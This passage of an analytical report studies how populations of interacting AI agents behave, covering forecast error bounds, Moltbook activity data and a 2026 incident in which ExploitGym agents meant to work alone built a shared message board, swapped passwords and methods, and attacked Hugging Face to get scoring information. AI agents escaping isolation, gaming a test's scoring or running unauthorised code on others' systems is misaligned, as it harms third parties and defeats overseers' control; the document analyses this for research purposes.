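Suppose two agents each say yes half the time but always give the same answer. A forecast that gives each an independent 50 per cent chance of saying yes is right about both, so both D(agent) terms are zero. But it gives two yeses a probability of one quarter, and two noes the same, when the true probability of each is one half. C is therefore ln(0.5/0.25), or 0.69. The forecast also implies that the agents disagree half the time, which they never do. If they always agree because they read the same message, a better rule could predict their answers from a record of the message's wording, but not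 from a record of opinions alone.

The sum has a term for every agent in every round. With 32 agents and eight rounds, that is 256 decisions, so a misprediction of 0.01 per decision adds up to D = 2.56. By a standard inequality, the forecast average of any group quantity is off by at most its range times √(D/2). The share of agents in favour has a range of 1, so guaranteeing that its average is off by at most 10 percentage points requires D to be at most 0.02. That allows less than 0.0001 per decision, even if the agents are independent. By comparison, adding the contacts' opinions lowered log loss by about 0.15 per decision.

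This guarantee covers the worst case. Real forecasts are usually more accurate, because errors in predicting different agents often cancel in the group's average. But no realistic score on single agents is good enough to guarantee an accurate forecast of the group.

Log loss cannot show how large D is either, because it also includes the agents' own randomness, which no rule can predict. Itkin did not measure C, so correlation between agents is only a possible cause of the reversals. The errors of Itkin's main rules are not evidence against the original rule, because Itkin's rules lacked the information about personas and questions that El and colleagues used.

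### What 24 new statements confirmed

In an earlier experiment with 20 new statements, Itkin found that adding past opinions to the rule improved its predictions of single agents for both a Qwen and a Gemma model. The change also improved the group forecasts for Qwen but made them worse for Gemma.

To check this, Itkin chose 24 more statements, fixed the rules and 28 comparisons before collecting any responses, and ran 192 groups of 16 or 64 agents for six rounds. All forecasts covered rounds four to six. The new runs did not confirm the contrast for forecasts that started from the first opinions. For both models, the effect of adding past opinions was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so there may still be one.

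Past opinions did help with Qwen once the forecaster had seen the first three rounds, reducing the squared error by about 12 per cent. But a much simpler forecast did far better, using only the probability that an agent now in favour will be in favour next round and the probability that an agent now against will be in favour next round. With these estimated from the first three rounds, the squared error was 0.0135, compared with 0.144 for a rule that used the contacts' opinions and was adjusted to the same rounds. For Gemma, neither approach had a robust advantage.

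The winning forecast includes no interaction between agents. Watching a group briefly may therefore be more useful than knowing its network, at least for predicting the next few rounds. But such a forecast can't predict a transition, because its two probabilities stay the same whatever the group does.

A smaller, exploratory test shows that the text of messages, which a record of opinions leaves out, can affect agreement. Itkin replaced the messages in agents' prompts with bare statements of agreement or disagreement and left all the opinions unchanged. Qwen agents showed no change on average, but agreement among Gemma agents rose by about 10 percentage points. The rise came entirely from prompts taken from Qwen groups. A rule based only on opinions might therefore work when all agents run on one model and fail when models are mixed.

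### What a test programme would contain

These results suggest measuring single agents in context, searching for bistable regions in a simulation, and then checking the simulation against whole groups.

The measurements should cover several ranges. An operator might describe 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 contacts to an agent and try up to ten different numbers of them in favour. With 200 queries for each combination, that takes at most 10,000 queries per question. Itkin used a few hundred to a few thousand queries for each fitted response and paid a few dollars, though larger models than DeepSeek's would cost more. The operator should start with a coarse grid and add queries where the response is steep, because small errors matter most there. The operator should then repeat some measurements with different wording, memories and messages, and include anything that shifts the response in the simulation.

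To search for bistable regions, the operator simulates the population using the measured responses in place of the language models. One run starts with nearly all agents in favour and another with nearly all against. If the two runs settle in different states, the population is bistable at those settings. Repeating this while changing one setting at a time produces a phase map.

El and colleagues did something similar with their fitted rule. They divided x by 41 values to make the simulated agents more or less random, and looked for the point where net opinion fluctuates most. For all four models and both kinds of question, the fitted rule was on the less random side of that point, where groups form strong opinions. This kind of search needs computing time but no queries to the language models. Its results are only as accurate as the measured responses, though, and El and colleagues did not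 check the location of the transition with real language models.

Running whole groups is the expensive part. According to Itkin, a single run with a thousand agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. Baumann and Starnini were able to run 1,200 cascades for every combination of post and network because they used a small open model. With a commercial model, an operator could test five settings, some well inside a predicted phase and some near a border, with ten runs from each of two starting points. Those 100 runs would cost a few thousand dollars. Smaller groups would be cheaper, but they may settle on a different outcome, as some did in the word-pair simulations.

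Ten runs per starting point are too few to find rare outcomes. They have a 60 per cent chance of missing an outcome that occurs 5 per cent of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The whole-group runs are better used to check the simulation, which can then estimate rare outcomes with little computation. The check should compare the variation between runs as well as the average. If real groups vary much more than simulated ones, their members' decisions may be correlated in a way that was not measured.

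Itkin recommends deciding beforehand which group quantity to forecast, how far ahead, and how much error is acceptable. The tests should use questions that were not used in the fitting, and the forecast should beat simple baseline forecasts that have the same information, including one that assumes nothing changes. A new model version or a reworded prompt can move the borders on the map. An operator can repeat the single-agent measurements and the simulation after every such change, but would probably have to reserve the whole-group runs for changes that shift the measured responses.

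## What is known about agent populations in real use

This kind of test programme assumes an operator who runs many interacting agents, and it is unclear how many such operators there are. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and selected 86 systems that were in service or on trial. Of the 67 systems whose builders named their main users, 92.5 per cent mainly served people and about five served other software. About two thirds of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Several models worked together in 59 per cent of the systems, but this often means that a program sends easy subtasks to a cheaper model, not that agents react to one another.

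These figures suggest that interacting populations were rare in 2025, though none of them is a count of such populations. The respondents also came largely from the researchers' own professional networks, and agents have become much more capable since. There appears to be no public count for 2026, but there are detailed records of two large populations from that year. One was on a social network built for agents, and the other was in a set of tests where the agents were supposed to work alone.

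### Moltbook in numbers

Moltbook opened in January 2026 and works like the discussion site Reddit, except that its members are AI agents. They post in communities devoted to particular topics, and comment and vote on one another's posts. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents up to 6 October.

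Registered accounts far outnumber active agents and are a poor measure of the population. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage that advertises more than 2.8 million agents. When the count was 1.5 million, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them all. The active population peaked near 124,000 agents a week during the launch and then quickly fell more than tenfold, so a phase map drawn for the launch weeks would soon have had the wrong population size.

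De Marzo and colleagues compared the agents' activity with published measurements of people. The table restates their fitted curves as ratios.

| Measure | Moltbook | People |
|---|---|---|
| Threads with over 1,000 comments, per 100 threads with over 100 | 6 | 13 to 20 (Reddit) |
| Upvotes on a post when its discussion is ten times as long | 6 times as many | About 10 times as many (Reddit) |
| Proportional growth of a discussion at ten hours, compared with one hour | A seventeenth | About a tenth (Twitter) |

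In both populations, a few posts attract most of the discussion and interest fades quickly. The clearest difference is the weaker growth of upvotes, which persisted when De Marzo and colleagues controlled for downvotes, the author's standing and the age of the post. They had first removed 0.8 per cent of the posts, which held about half of all stored comments, because spam programs had flooded them.

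Researchers sometimes take such lopsided distributions as a sign that a system is close to a tipping point. The shape of the discussions is a more direct test, and on Moltbook it gives no sign of one. At a tipping point, each comment would prompt exactly one further comment on average, and discussions would be on the border between dying out and growing without limit. In theory, a discussion with four times as many comments would then be twice as deep (in replies to replies) and twice as wide. On Moltbook it is only about 1.15 times as deep and 4.6 times as wide, because most comments reply directly to the post. This test cannot detect an idea that spreads from one thread to another.

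De Marzo and colleagues attribute the patterns to agents following majorities and preferring popular content. That may be right, but a feed that ranks posts by votes would also concentrate comments on a few posts, even if the agents ignored vote counts.

### How much of it people drove

Agents on Moltbook typically wake at fixed intervals, often every four hours, and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this difference in timing to estimate how many agents acted on their own during 14 days around the launch. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

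Of the 55,932 agents in the data, 9,838 had posted often enough to be scored. Of these, 15.3 per cent scored as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent in between. Li also traced six widely reported episodes, including the founding of a religion, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts had written 32 per cent of all comments.

A shutdown of the site provided some support for treating irregular posting times as a sign of human influence. The shutdown logged every agent out for about 44 hours, and 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards were irregular posters, presumably because their owners were paying attention. But irregular timing has other causes. An agent that posts exactly every four hours except for one two-day gap would have an irregularity score of about 1.6 over 11 intervals and count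 as human-influenced. Promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts showed no relation to the timing.

Regular timing does not make an agent independent either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If thousands of agents express similar views, their owners may have given them similar instructions.

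### A threshold fitted to Moltbook

Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, come closest to placing a real agent population on a phase map. In their model, a share ρ of the agents follows some norm. Agents abandon the norm at rate μ, adopt it from single contacts at a rate set by β₁, and adopt it from several contacts acting together at a rate set by β₂. Leaving out two corrections, the equation is

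dρ/dt = −μρ + (1 − ρ)(β₁ρ + β₂Φρ²)

Φ, a number that describes the network, is higher when an agent's contacts also interact with one another and when the members of a thread are about equally active across the site. Lu and colleagues put it at 0.65 for Moltbook, where a few very active agents dominate, and at 1.25 for a conference whose 403 attendees wore proximity sensors. They conclude that the conference could be bistable, with the norm either absent or widespread, and that Moltbook could not.

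Solving the equation shows why Φ alone cannot settle this. If μ is 1, there are two stable states only when β₁ is below 1 and

β₂Φ > (1 + √(1 − β₁))²

With β₁ = 0.8, for example, β₂Φ has to exceed about 2.1. If β₁ is above 1, the norm spreads from any small seed, whatever Φ is. The position on the map therefore depends on how readily agents respond to one another, which Φ does not measure. When Lu and colleagues varied three uncertain numbers in their full model, only 31 per cent of the combinations made the conference bistable and Moltbook not bistable.

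Their own simulations also show that a norm can spread without bistability. When 5 per cent of 100 simulated agents followed the norm at the start, it reached 91 per cent if agents met in pairs. If they met in threes and adopted the norm only when a majority of the group already had, it reached 2 per cent. For the norm to spread widely in groups of three, about 10 per cent of the agents had to follow it at the start.

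Lu and colleagues calculate that a norm on Moltbook would need a seed of more than 30 per cent, and contrast this with the site's actual reply rate of 6.5 per cent. The comparison is weak because replying to a post is not the same as adopting a norm. The reply rate is also doubtful, since De Marzo and colleagues analysed posts over a longer period and found that about 44 per cent had at least one comment. Two thirds of the agents in Lu and colleagues' data also showed at least one sign of belonging to a coordinated group of fake accounts.

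Lu and colleagues fitted their model to past activity, so even a perfect fit would not have been a forecast. No phase map appears to have predicted any behavior of Moltbook's agents in advance.

### Agents that were meant to be alone

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened instead, based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. (METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

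The agents all got software through one shared service, and some found they could leave messages there. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up what became the main message board and asked for help on it. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most appear to have been looking for information about how the test was scored.

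OpenAI had intended an interaction range of zero, but any agent that found the board could read messages from all the others. An agent could usefully read only some of these messages, and the list soon became so long that some agents set up separate mailboxes.

Earlier runs had already produced such a board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run. One of the company's teams noticed message-board activity later that month, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not understand its significance. They had the shared service rebuilt, which erased the messages, but new agents were communicating through it again within about a day of the tests restarting. The earlier runs were enough to foresee a message board in July without a phase map.

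On 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The rise began after one agent found a method that worked and another posted it. A discovery useful to every agent could have produced this curve. The curve also resembles the jump of an order parameter at a tipping point, but it shows change over time rather than in response to a varied setting.

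### Common cause or mutual influence

Agents with the same training and incentives may act alike without influencing one another, just as jackdaws heading for the same roost would fly in parallel even if they ignored each other. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal OpenAI model. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. The agents also faced the same difficulty, since 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

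The agents' stated reasons fit this explanation fairly well. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. For 97 of them, the reasons included getting information about the scoring or access to it. For 25, they included an assignment from another agent, and for 21, helping the others. METR did not check the classifications in detail.

Yet the agents clearly affected one another. They used passwords and methods that others had posted, which they could not have learned from shared training. OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest, while others read the board and refused to take part.

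In one group, two agents seem to have invented mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, and a later agent looked at an existing mailbox and copied the idea.

On Moltbook, it is hard to tell whether agents influence one another or react separately to the same subject. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that hostile early posts in a thread increased conflict in later replies, and that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes. The upvote result suggests that agents respond to one another's votes, but the increase in conflict could also arise if a contentious subject provoked hostility throughout the thread.

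The crucial unknown about the July attack is how many agents would have joined if they had learned of the method but not of the other attackers. METR's data can't be used to estimate this number because they include only agents that reached the board, with no comparison group of agents that had the same tasks but no contact.

Repeated runs would help show whether agents joined the attack independently or because others had, but the incident provides only one. METR counted 533 agents active on the board at the time. If each had joined independently with a probability of 0.9, between 87 and 93 per cent would have taken part in nearly every run. If agents joined mainly because others had, the attack might have stopped early in some runs and drawn in almost everyone in others.

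### What would show a transition

Any correlation in the July records between an agent's participation in the attack and the number of contacts it had or messages it had read could be misleading. An agent that ran for longer had more time both to read messages and to join the attack, so the two would rise together even if the messages had no effect. Reasoning effort could distort the comparison in the same way, because OpenAI reports that agents using an extremely large amount of it drove most of the incident.

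An experiment in a sealed simulation could avoid this by randomizing what each agent sees. All the agents would get the same impossible task. Some would read about a method of attack, some that other agents had joined, some both, and the rest neither. The experimenters would also vary the number of agents said to have joined, perhaps from none to 700.

If participation depended only on whether agents knew the method, a common cause would be the better explanation. If it rose steeply with the number of other attackers, agents would be influencing one another, and the measured responses could be used to simulate the whole population. A transition would appear as an abrupt change in participation as the number of contacts increased. Testing for bistability would also require populations that start with different numbers of attackers.

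No such experiment appears to have been published. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT. An agent's own settings can therefore have a large effect, but the test does not show how the number of other agents matters. Such an experiment would probably have to use a different model, since OpenAI has deactivated the one behind most of the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5 per cent of the agents involved, would be a natural substitute.
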